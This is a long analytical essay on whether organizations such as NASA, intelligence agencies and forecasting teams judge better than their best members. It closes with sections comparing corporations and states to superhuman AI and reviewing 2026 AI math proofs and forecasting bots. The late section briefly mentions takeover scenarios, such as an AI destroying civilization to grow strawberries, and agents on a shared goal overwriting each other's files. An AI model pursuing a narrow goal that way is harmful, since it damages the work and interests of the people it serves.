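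*Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database* notes that Flyvbjerg's data are not freely accessible, and argues that projects can do more good than harm despite large forecasting errors. Suppose a government expects a railway to cost $1 billion and bring benefits worth $2 billion. If it costs 50% more and delivers 20% less, the benefits of $1.6 billion still exceed the cost of $1.5 billion. Flyvbjerg's figures also don't compare organizations with their best members, who might have made equally bad forecasts. But they suggest that a project as successful as Apollo is very unusual.

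China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, was at least as ambitious as Apollo and ended in disaster. Mao Zedong's government moved farmers into communes and tried to industrialize the country within a few years. *China's Great Leap* (An, Li and Yang, 2001) attributes the disaster to a systemic failure of central planning. The government expected collectivization to make farms much more productive, so it moved resources from farming to industry and took too much grain from the peasants. Grain output fell sharply, and tens of millions of people died in the famine.

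The country had enough food at first. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61* (2010) found that food production in 1959 was almost three times what the population needed to survive, and that regions producing more food per person had higher death rates. It explains this by the government's difficulty in collecting new information and responding to it. Suppose that each person needs 100 units of grain and the state plans to take everything above that, but the harvest is 20% smaller than expected. If the state still takes the planned amount, the more productive region is left with less food:

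| Region | Expected harvest per person | Amount taken | Actual harvest | Food left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More productive | 300 | 200 | 240 | 40 |
| Less productive | 150 | 50 | 120 | 70 |

During the Great Leap Forward, villagers could see that they had too little grain, so in this respect the Chinese state was less intelligent than ordinary farmers. It also discouraged criticism. When the defense minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the policy in 1959, Mao dismissed him. Los Alamos had also planned around a false assumption, that a gun-type bomb would work with plutonium, but its leaders abandoned the design when measurements showed that it would not.

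### Challenger

NASA later failed to listen to engineers. On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in a booster rocket, and hot gas had escaped through it.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the decision to launch. The day before, forecasters expected about 26°F at launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that cold O-rings would seal too slowly and recommended against launching below 53°F, the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers objected, and one said he was "appalled" by the recommendation. Thiokol's managers then asked for a five-minute private discussion, which lasted about thirty minutes. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch.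 A senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Thiokol then recommended launching.

The NASA managers who heard the objections thought they had resolved the matter and did not report it to their superiors. The launch director never learned of the objections, and later said he would not have launched at that temperature if he had known. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, the hierarchy avoids disastrous mistakes because each level judges the project independently, but here the upper levels approved the launch without knowing about the engineers' doubts.

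The engineers were right to oppose the launch, but they didn't have a convincing analysis. The worst leak of soot past an O-ring had occurred on the coldest flight, but soot had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly admitted he could not quantify the danger. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later compared all the earlier flights, including those without damage. O-rings had suffered heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be only about 0.3%. NASA and Thiokol had the data for this comparison, so they could have known more than the engineers did.

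The managers also wanted proof that the launch was unsafe. Brian Russell, one of the Thiokol engineers, told The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger* that proving this is impossible because "you have to show that it's going to fail". The managers did not need such proof to justify waiting. Suppose a day's delay costs $1 million and losing a shuttle costs $2 billion. Even without counting the lives of the crew, waiting a day is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of disaster by more than one in 2,000.

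In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan argues that the launch was a disastrous mistake rather than misconduct. She introduced the term "normalization of deviance" for the way an organization gets used to breaking its own safety rules. As Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains, NASA came to accept the O-ring problem because the shuttle kept returning safely. But 24 safe flights are weak evidence of safety, because even with a 3% chance of disaster on each flight, there would be a 48% chance of 24 successes in a row.

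Houbolt spent more than a year making his case and took it directly to one of NASA's most senior officials, whereas Boisjoly and Thompson had one evening and had to rely on managers to pass on their warning.

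## What intelligence agencies' failures show

Intelligence agencies produce only judgments, whereas the managers who cleared Challenger for launch also had a rocket program to run. The largest agencies have able staff, budgets of billions of dollars and access to secret messages, but they can't make up for poor thinking by building something. They are therefore a hard test of whether organizations out-think their members. Official inquiries have also reconstructed who knew what before the worst failures, so one can ask whether some member or office had better judgment than the agency and, if so, what stopped it from prevailing.

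### Pearl Harbor

On December 7, 1941, Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii and killed about 2,400 people. American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages for more than a year. In 1946, a joint congressional committee found that several people had come close to the truth.

In March 1941 Frederick Martin and Patrick Bellinger, who commanded the Army's and Navy's aircraft in Hawaii, wrote that the most likely and most dangerous attack was a surprise air raid, probably at dawn. In October American codebreakers translated a message in which Tokyo asked its Honolulu consulate to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report the ships in each. Colonel Rufus Bratton, who ran the Far Eastern section of Army intelligence, thought the message showed unusual interest in the harbor. Others in Washington attributed it to Japanese thoroughness,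 and nobody sent it to the commanders in Hawaii. On the morning of the attack, two privates at a radar station detected a large group of aircraft almost an hour before the first bombs fell. The lieutenant who took their call was expecting American bombers from California and told them not to worry.

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter argued in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) that these signals are obvious only in hindsight. At the time they were lost in "noise", meaning evidence that was irrelevant or pointed elsewhere. Much of it pointed to Southeast Asia, which Japan also attacked. Even Bratton, who on the last morning expected an attack on an American base in the Pacific, did not know which one.

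Secrecy made the signals harder to combine. Only a few people in Washington were allowed to read the decoded messages, and they had to return each copy, so they could not easily compare messages. Organizations that divide information this way create a hidden profile on purpose. The Manhattan Project also divided information among its workers, but its leaders knew which parts had to fit together. An intelligence agency often can't know in advance who will need a particular fact.

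### The 1973 Arab–Israeli war

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on October 6, 1973. Israeli military intelligence had watched both armies gather at the borders but still thought war unlikely. A commission under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court, blamed an assumption that Israelis called "the Concept", which was that Egypt would not fight until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. The Concept was originally based on good evidence, but Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, decided in late 1972 to stop waiting for such weapons.

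A ruling assumption of this kind lets analysts explain away each new warning sign. Israeli analysts thought the Egyptian troops at the Suez Canal were on an exercise. Benjamin Siman-Tov, a lieutenant in Southern Command's intelligence branch, wrote on October 1 and October 3 that the exercise might be cover for a real attack. His superior left this out of the command's reports because it contradicted headquarters' view, so the government's advisers did not see it before the war.

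Yet Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, whose judgment prevailed, had recently been right. In the spring of 1973 he said that war was very unlikely, while the chief of staff, David Elazar, ordered costly preparations for one. No war came, so anyone who trusted the person who had been right last time would have trusted Zeira in October.

### Iraq's weapons

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. Inspectors who searched the country after the 2003 invasion found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear program had ended in 1991. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2004 that the evidence did not support most of the estimate's main judgments.

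Two departments had disagreed about the nuclear program. Much of the case rested on aluminum tubes that Iraq had tried to buy, which the CIA believed were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Energy Department, which employed the government's leading centrifuge experts, thought the tubes were probably for something else. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed. It also doubted a report that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa and found no compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a full nuclear program.

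The classified estimate included these dissents. But a joint estimate is supposed to give the agencies' common view, and most agencies sided with the CIA. If they had given more weight to expertise, as the formula for weighted voting does, Energy's view of the tubes should have prevailed. The public version, released a few days later, mentioned that some specialists disagreed, but not that they included the government's centrifuge experts.

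Neither department was right about everything. Energy still thought, based on other evidence, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, and State accepted that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Deferring to State would have improved the nuclear judgment but not corrected the errors about chemical and biological weapons. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied the case in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), argued that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but probably would not have led them to the opposite conclusion.

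### 7 October 2023

Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza on October 7, 2023, fifty years and a day after the 1973 war began. By Israeli counts, the attackers killed around 1,200 people (Connor, 2025, *Israel fires senior officers over October 7 'failure'*). Milshtein (2026) argues in *50 years and one day* that Israel studied the 1973 surprise attack for decades and then repeated many of the same mistakes, including groupthink, contempt for the enemy and too much confidence in technology.

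This time the army's Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, had uncovered Hamas's plan more than a year before the October 7 attack, and the plan was written up in a 2022 intelligence report under the name "Jericho Wall". According to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct 7 failures*, military intelligence dismissed the plan as unrealistic. The prevailing assumption was that the fighting of May 2021 had weakened Hamas and deterred it from any major action.

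Some people in lower ranks disagreed. In July 2023 an experienced analyst in Unit 8200 warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan, and that the plan was meant to start a war. A colonel in the division responsible for Gaza praised her work but called the scenario imaginary. Young soldiers who watched the border through cameras had also reported Hamas's training, and some later said their commanders had ignored them.

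The plan had reached senior officers too. At a General Staff meeting in July 2022, Yaron Finkelman, then head of the Operations Division, ordered preparations for war based on Jericho Wall, but no action followed, ynetnews reports. By October 2023 Finkelman commanded the southern front, and Shlomi Binder, the operations chief at the time, had never been briefed on the plan. On the night of the attack, Binder heard about unusual activity in Gaza five hours after the intelligence services first noticed it, according to ynetnews' *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas' Oct. 7 plan*. Compartmentalization can explain why Binder did not prepare for such an attack, but not why no one acted on Finkelman's order.

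A panel of former officers under Sami Turgeman reviewed 25 of the army's inquiries and interviewed 80 officials. In November 2025 it concluded that the surprise did not result from a lack of information and that the intelligence "could and should have led to an alert", according to JNS's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*. The army then appointed another retired general, Roni Numa, to examine how it had handled reports about Hamas's intentions since 2018, which its first inquiries had left out. In July 2026 Numa partly blamed reliance on technology, according to Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026).

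These findings come mainly from the army's examination of itself. *The verdict is clear* (Shoval, 2025) objected that the chief of staff was essentially investigating himself. Numa's mandate also did not cover political leaders. *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* (Helm, 2026) reports that Israel was still waiting for a state commission of inquiry in October 2026. The public record therefore contains much more about where officers stopped the warnings than about what ministers would have done with them.

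### Many warnings, few attacks

In all four cases somebody had a better judgment than the organization, at least on part of the question. But inquiries investigate failures, while agencies often keep their successes secret, and a warning that prevents an attack may look mistaken afterwards. Friedman and Zeckhauser note in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that many scholars and officials think critics generalize from a handful of cases. Nobody could check whether such cases were typical of US agencies, because those agencies did not systematically score their estimates.

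Someone in a large agency also nearly always disagrees. If 100 analysts each independently have a 1% chance of raising a false alarm in a quiet week, the chance that at least one will is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The fact that someone predicted an attack is therefore weak evidence that they were a better judge. We would also need to know how often they had warned of attacks that never came, which inquiries rarely report.

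The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that intelligence failures are inevitable. Evidence about an enemy's plans is ambiguous, and leaders who respond to every warning soon stop taking warnings seriously. He thought the most important mistakes were usually made by the leaders who received intelligence, rather than by the people who collected or analyzed it.

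A calculation shows how difficult the leaders' position is. Suppose an enemy attacks in two of 1,000 weeks, and a warning office raises the alarm before 90% of attacks but also in 5% of quiet weeks. The leaders would then receive about 52 alarms, of which about 50 would be false.

| When leaders respond | Attacks they prepare for | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One office warns | 1.8 of 2 | 50 | 3.5% |
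| Either of two offices warns | 1.98 of 2 | 97 | 2% |
| Both of two offices warn | 1.6 of 2 | 2.5 | 39% |

The office is good at its job, yet about 28 of every 29 alarms are false. Requiring a second office to agree removes most of the false alarms, but only if the two offices make mistakes independently. If both believe in the Concept, they will miss the same attacks.

A lone warning can still justify a response. If 3.5% of alarms are real, responding to all of them is worthwhile as long as being prepared for an attack prevents more than 29 times as much harm as a false alarm causes. A full mobilization might not meet that standard, since it is expensive and can itself provoke a war. Keeping a few more soldiers and helicopters near Gaza would probably have met it easily. False alarms are therefore a better excuse for Zeira's superiors than for the Israeli army in 2023, which had the attack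 plan and cheaper ways to prepare for it.

Some intelligence officers think inquiries expect too much of agencies. *Limits of Prediction*, an article in the CIA's journal, criticizes inquiries for suggesting that a little more information or coordination would have prevented the failure. The four cases partly support this criticism, since the decisive facts were often already available to people who did not believe them.

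### How accurate analysts usually are

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined how well an agency does in ordinary times by scoring 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian government unit that covered the Middle East and Africa. Its 15 analysts had given numerical probabilities in internal versions of their reports between 2005 and 2011, and 94% of the forecasts were on the right side of 50%.

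Mandel and Barnes measured error with the Brier score, the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score splits into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error.

Uncertainty is the score from always forecasting the overall frequency of events. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't, and calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities are from the actual frequencies. The Canadians' score was 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074. Their forecasts explained about 76% of the variation in outcomes (0.182/0.240), compared with about 20% for the best political experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock.

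The Canadians' main fault was too little confidence, especially on important questions. Their questions may also have been easier than those Tetlock's experts faced. One was whether either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months, which the analysts called very unlikely. But *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up that examined 3,622 forecasts, found no evidence that easy topics were the main explanation for their accuracy. Another problem is that Mandel and Barnes left out forecasts with no numbers or no clear outcome. Even when they counted the forecasts without numbers as 50%, though, the score rose only to 0.097.

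An intelligence agency can be accurate on average and still miss every surprise attack. In the example above, an agency that predicted peace every week would be right 99.8% of the time.

The Canadian study also doesn't show whether the unit was better than its best analyst. Managers reviewed each forecast and colleagues often contributed, so Mandel and Barnes call the results an "organizational product". Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't, but a fair comparison between the unit and its best analyst would need the analysts' own forecasts from before the reviews.

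### The Good Judgment Project

A forecasting tournament let researchers separate individual skill from the effects of organization. From 2011 to 2015, an American government agency that funds intelligence research paid five university-based teams to compete at predicting world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and won.

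*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the tournament's first two years. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams, with or without training in probability. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people, for example, to ask how often similar events had happened before. After the first year, the researchers put 60 top performers, whom they called superforecasters, into five elite teams. The table gives the average Brier scores for the second year, on questions that stayed open for at least a month. These scores add the squared errors for both possible outcomes, so someone who always answered 50% to a yes-or-no question would score 0.5.

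| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters in elite teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle period, training reduced error by about 8% for people working alone, and teamwork reduced it by about 20%. Discussion may have helped more than in most of the earlier experiments because members wrote to each other over months and kept their own forecasts, so they did not have to wait to speak or settle on one answer. But these scores are averages over individuals. They show that teamwork improved the typical member, which is close to weak synergy, but they don't compare a team with its best member.

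The superforecasters did best by far, partly because of their individual ability. If their first-year results had been mostly luck, they should have fallen back towards the average in the second year, and they did not. Working with one another may also have helped, but the researchers did not randomly assign them to the elite teams, so the table can't separate the two effects.

The project then combined individual forecasts into one. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, report that its best formula gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records or who put in more effort. It averaged the logarithms of the odds and usually pushed the result further from 50%. Without the weights, the formula is

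ln(P/(1 − P)) = a × average of ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)),

where pᵢ is each person's probability, P is the group's and a is a number estimated from past questions.

Suppose three people each think an event is 70% likely. If they have all read the same news, the group should also say 70%. But if each started at 50% and moved to 70% because of a different piece of evidence, the three pieces together justify about 93%, which corresponds to a = 3. The group can then be better informed than any member, even if the members don't exchange any facts. Like voting, the method fails for a hidden profile, where it would make the group more confident in the wrong option.

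This kind of aggregation beat the simple average of an untreated control group by as much as 60%. That figure includes the effects of selection, training and teams as well as the formula.

### Forecasters against analysts with secrets

The project became famous for the claim that its top forecasters outperformed professional intelligence analysts. In November 2013, The Washington Post's *More Chatter Than Needed* cited an unnamed participant who said they did about 30% better than the average analyst with access to intercepts and other secrets. *Superforecasters* (Karvetski, 2021), a white paper from the company that grew out of the project, repeated a figure of "over 30%". If amateurs relying on newspapers could beat these analysts by that much, the agencies would seem to add very little to their members' abilities.

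The company has since corrected the claim. In a post on the EA Forum, two of its executives wrote that they had no data comparing individual superforecasters with individual analysts. In the available comparison, Seth Goldstein and colleagues used 139 questions from 2013 and 2014 to compare the project's best method of combining forecasts with a prediction market on a classified network. The project's method used forecasts from ordinary forecasters as well as superforecasters. In the market, analysts traded points on whether events would happen, and the price served as the group's probability. The error of the project's combined forecasts was 34.7% lower than the market's.

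Part of this gap probably came from the method of combining forecasts. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review by a research consultancy, points out that the project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market. A simple average of the project's forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. The researchers also picked the best formula for combining forecasts after seeing the results, although several others came within 2% of it. The analysts may have been forecasting outside their specialties, so the comparison is not a good test of experts.

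The comparison does suggest that the agencies could have got more from the same people. A separate study, *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018), compared the analysts' market with 41 classified reports that gave the consensus of leading experts from several agencies. The reports expressed probabilities in words, so five experienced analysts who had not written them estimated the probabilities that the reports implied for a total of 99 questions. On average, the market's probabilities were 0.114 closer to the truth than these estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1.

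Mandel (2019) reanalyzed the data and noticed that the five readers had also given their own forecasts before opening the reports.

| Source of the forecast | Average Brier score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts | 0.194 |
| Readers' interpretation of the reports | 0.252 |

So analysts working alone, with less expertise than the people who wrote the reports, did about as well as a market with several hundred regular participants. They also appeared to do better than the official consensus. But Mandel doubts that the last figure measures the reports at all, because readers who forecast badly themselves also attributed bad forecasts to the reports, whose vague wording could be read in many ways.

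The most accurate reader scored 0.145, better than the market, and the least accurate scored 0.362. The readers did not all answer the same questions, and nobody had identified the best one beforehand, so the 0.145 may be partly luck. Mandel proposed a cleaner test in which individual analysts, small teams and the market would all answer the same questions, but he added that agencies rarely give researchers the chance to run one.

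## Firms and states as a precedent for superhuman AI

Some writers think large organizations are already superhuman agents whose history shows what to expect from superhuman AI. Others find the comparison misleading. Much of the dispute is about whether the comparison concerns intelligence or power, because a firm or state can dominate people without thinking better than they do.

### The case that organizations already qualify

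In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, Kuipers (2012) argued that corporations fit a standard textbook definition of an intelligent agent, since they take in information, make plans and act on them. A large corporation is also a separate agent from everyone in it. Apple, for example, fired its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. Kuipers thought robots were very unlikely to take over the world, but he worried that corporations might subjugate people.

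He did not think corporations surpass people in every way. He thought they lack imagination, the ability to picture something that does not exist yet, and cited Jobs's vision for Apple's products as something only individuals can contribute. He also called the firing of Jobs unwise, so his best evidence that a corporation is a distinct agent is also an example of a corporation with worse judgment than its most gifted member.

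Many AI theorists fear that a machine able to improve its own intelligence could quickly surpass human intelligence. In *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, Benthall replied that organizations already improve themselves by hiring analysts, buying computers and paying for AI research. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran an AI safety institute, had told him that no organization is as good as people at everything, and that skull size limits the brains an organization can use. Benthall answered that only the skills relevant to an organization's goals should count, and that an organization includes its computers as well as its people.

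How far an organization can improve itself depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier. If a reform raises its abilities by 10%, and each reform makes possible another half as large, its abilities will level off about 21% above where they started. If each reform instead leads to another 10% gain, they will grow exponentially. Yudkowsky doubts that corporations can keep improving in this way, because they can't change how their employees' brains work. Few of them even run internal prediction markets, perhaps because accurate forecasts would embarrass overconfident managers.

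Counting computers as part of the organization also makes the comparison circular. If an AI model counts as part of the company that runs it, then some companies are now better at mathematics than any human, but only because they own an AI. Miles avoided this problem by comparing AI with corporations that don't use AI.

The political theorist David Runciman extended the argument to states in *The Handover* (2023). He described modern states and corporations as artificial agents, made up of people and built long before computers existed. They can borrow money, own property and outlive all their members. People became richer and safer by handing decisions to states and corporations, but also came to depend on agents without human feelings.

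*Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) began with Elon Musk's example of an AI assigned to pick strawberries that destroys civilization to grow more of them. Chiang thought this AI behaved like a company that pursues growth at any cost and never asks whether its goal makes sense. He concluded that technology executives who feared such machines had created "a devil in their own image".

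### Objections to the comparison

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied to Chiang in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He agreed that corporations and future AIs may both pursue a narrow goal while ignoring most of what people value. For example, Facebook's employees know that people enjoy offline friendships, but the company has little incentive to act on that knowledge. Alexander objected, however, to using the resemblance as evidence that AI is not dangerous. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, and nobody concludes that fusion power is therefore impossible. He added that Bostrom and Yudkowsky, rather than Silicon Valley executives, first developed the theory behind the fear of AI.

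Some of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point, because Chiang was writing about the dangers of capitalism and using AI as an illustration. If so, Chiang's essay gives no reason to worry less about AI, since capitalism and AI could both be dangerous. Another reader mentioned the novelist Charles Stross, who calls corporations "slow AI" and uses their history to guess how faster AI might develop.

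Yudkowsky accepts that corporations are superhuman at work that many people can do in parallel, such as designing an airliner. On other tasks, he expects them to do no better than a very capable person. He doubts that a company the size of Microsoft could have played Go in 2010 much better than its strongest player, or beaten the world champion. He thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than airliner design, and that companies therefore often have worse strategies than their smartest employee would choose.

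Miles concluded that corporations are somewhat better than people in some respects and somewhat worse in others. One limit is that a corporation can't use a good idea unless somebody recognizes it. In 2016 AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that commentators at first took for a mistake. Miles thinks a team of human players would have rejected that move even if one of them had suggested it.

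### Whether anyone can see a better strategy

Yudkowsky's main test for superintelligence is efficiency, which Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines relative to an observer. An agent is epistemically efficient if you can't predict in which direction its estimates will be wrong. It is instrumentally efficient if you can't think of a strategy that would serve its goals better than the one it chose. If U measures how fully the agent achieves its goals and s is its strategy, then

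E[U(s)] ≥ E[U(h)]

for every strategy h that you can think of. A modern chess program is efficient in this sense relative to an ordinary player, who should assume that any strange-looking move by the program is a good one.

Corporations fail this test. According to Arbital, a company's share price often jumps when it fires its chief executive or drops a policy that investors had long known to be a mistake. The mistake lasts because investors can't profit by correcting it.

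Jenter and colleagues found that some companies' share prices rose by 11% or more after their chief executives died suddenly. This gives a rough idea of how large such mistakes can be, although some of the rises must have been ordinary fluctuations. The deaths also reveal only mistakes that depend on one executive, and companies can make many others.

The test would be too strict if it counted every mistake that somebody noticed as a failure. Suppose a firm makes 100 yes-or-no decisions and gets 90 right, while each of 1,000 critics, judging independently, gets 60 right. About 600 critics will be right on each of the firm's ten mistakes. But when any one critic disagrees with the firm, the firm is right 86% of the time, so no critic could improve the firm's decisions by overruling it. Arbital avoids this problem by counting only errors that an observer can systematically predict.

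This rules out using hindsight, which is how people picked Hart-Smith out of Boeing's thousands of engineers. The American estimate of Iraq's weapons is a clearer case of a predictable error, because anyone in the government could have known beforehand that the Energy Department had the best centrifuge experts.

Markets do better than firms, but only on the epistemic half of the test. Arbital's example is that nobody can reliably predict 10% changes in the share prices of large American companies a month ahead. Smaller markets are easier to beat. The Good Judgment Project's best method, for example, was clearly more accurate than the intelligence analysts' market. Markets don't choose between plans, so nobody knows how to pay one to design a nuclear reactor that no engineer could improve on.

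A commenter on Arbital's page objected that an AI could be dangerous, or transform the economy, long before it was better than people in every way. Efficiency would then be sufficient but not necessary for most of the effects expected from superintelligence. This seems right, so a corporation that fails the test may still have something in common with a dangerous AI. In reply to a comment, AI Impacts made the related point that efficiency is relative, so history might still contain useful examples of people trying to constrain an institution that later became efficient relative to them.

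### What AI changes about working in groups

Human groups have limits that AI might escape. The last column of the table shows what researchers have found in teams of AI agents so far.

| Limit on human groups | How AI could escape it | Results from AI teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can copy the best member | Run many copies of the best model | At equal cost, one agent usually did as well as a team (Lyu and colleagues) |
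| Members communicate slowly | Exchange whole files, or even internal states | Agents told who the expert was still diluted its answer (Pappu and colleagues) |
| More people don't speed up serial steps | Run each agent on faster hardware | Extra agents hardly helped on serial tasks (Mieczkowski and colleagues) |
| Members have their own interests | Give every agent the same goal | Agents with a common goal still overwrote each other's files (Mieczkowski and colleagues) |
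| Brains have a fixed size | Train a larger or better model | Newer models gained less from delegating (Lyu and colleagues) |

Copying an expert solves the problem of finding a good substitute, but copies tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.8, averaging the answers of an unlimited number of copies is only as accurate as averaging those of 1.25 independent judges. Copies are therefore much better at doing a large amount of work than at checking one another.

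Faster hardware can shorten the serial part of a job, which adding people can't do. In the example of Amdahl's law, no number of people could finish the 100-day job in less than the 10 days of work that must be done in sequence. A single worker who thought ten times as fast would also finish in 10 days, and a hundred such workers would finish in 1.1 days.

Yudkowsky expects copies of an AI to cooperate perfectly. That would remove the losses economists attribute to idle or self-interested employees, but agents with the same goal can still misunderstand an instruction or start a task too early. An AI's strongest advantage may be that its developers can enlarge or improve one mind instead of adding more, which no firm can do with its chief engineer.

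### Proofs of long-open conjectures

In October 2026 OpenAI published 372 results on open mathematical problems, all from an unreleased model. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, drew attention to its proof of Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns large systems of equations of the form

xᵢ − xⱼ = bᵢⱼ (mod p),

where p is a large constant. Even if some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations, the conjecture holds that it is NP-hard to find values that satisfy just 1% of them. This means that a fast method for doing so would also solve a huge class of other problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution.

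Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist married to Aaronson, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. Such proofs rely on a code, a redundant way of writing down a solution so that a few spot checks can expose a false one. Moshkovitz explained in a lecture, described in Aaronson's *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (2026), that earlier attempts had got stuck on the limitations of two known codes. The model constructed a new code. She called it "alien craziness" on first reading, but after studying it for several weeks with Khot, other specialists and an AI model, she could explain it in public.

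So people can recognize a very deep idea that none of them came up with. OpenAI had also published a computer-checkable version of the proof, which helped because the specialists didn't have to decide whether such a strange construction was worth their time. The limit Miles described may therefore matter less in mathematics than in corporate strategy, where strange ideas are harder to check.

A single agent seems to have done most of this work. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reported that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the average computation as roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) concludes that this is too little computation for thousands of agents. It mentions one exception, a proof that the Riemann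 zeta function has no zeros in the outer quarter of the strip where mathematicians had been unable to rule them out. The Unique Games proof therefore probably came from one agent, although a single agent may follow several lines of reasoning at once.

OpenAI had used a large team of AI agents a month earlier. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the equations for smooth fluid motion can break down in finite time, settling a question that had been open for about 90 years. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, which is about 100 years of work if all of them ran throughout. The result shows that a huge team of agents can make progress on a deep problem, but showing that the team was more intelligent than its best member would require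 comparing it with one agent given the same amount of computation.

For other proofs, it is unclear who or what did the work. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable proof. A startup called Physical Superintelligence ran its own software on an internal Claude model to prove another conjecture, which Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. Aaronson does not know how much the software contributed.

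These proofs are much better evidence of superhuman depth than anything a firm or state has done. Mathematicians had shared their methods and partial results for decades without solving these problems, and one model then solved many of them in hours. But the model failed on most of the about 4,000 problems OpenAI posed, producing 372 results.

Some of its advantage may also be speed rather than depth. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result took between 1 million and 20 million tokens. A person writing 1,000 words a day would need 2 to 41 years to write that much. Mathematicians might soon have solved some of the problems themselves. Aaronson thinks they would very likely have proved his conjecture within some years. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists hurried to publish their own milestone result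 amid rumors of the AI proof.

The model also fails Arbital's test. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14 others within days. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper so badly written that she could not read it without help from an AI. An agent can evidently have ideas that a whole profession had missed and still make mistakes that members of that profession can point out.

### Professional forecasters against bots

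Comparisons in mathematics are between a model and a research community that worked for decades under quite different conditions. Forecasting tournaments are more even because people and machines answer the same questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with teams of AI forecasting programs, or bots, on the forecasting site Metaculus. A negative score means the professionals did better.

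| Team of bots | Points per question against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026, top ten bots | −0.26 |
| Summer 2026, all 274 bots | −12.08 |

The summer result for the top ten is a statistical tie, but four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. Combining forecasts may therefore have helped the bots more than the people, although a tie between teams is too imprecise to establish this. Weak members can hurt a team of machines too. The combined forecast of all 274 bots scored poorly, which resembles what Mannes and colleagues found in human crowds, where a few good judges did at least as well as everyone together.

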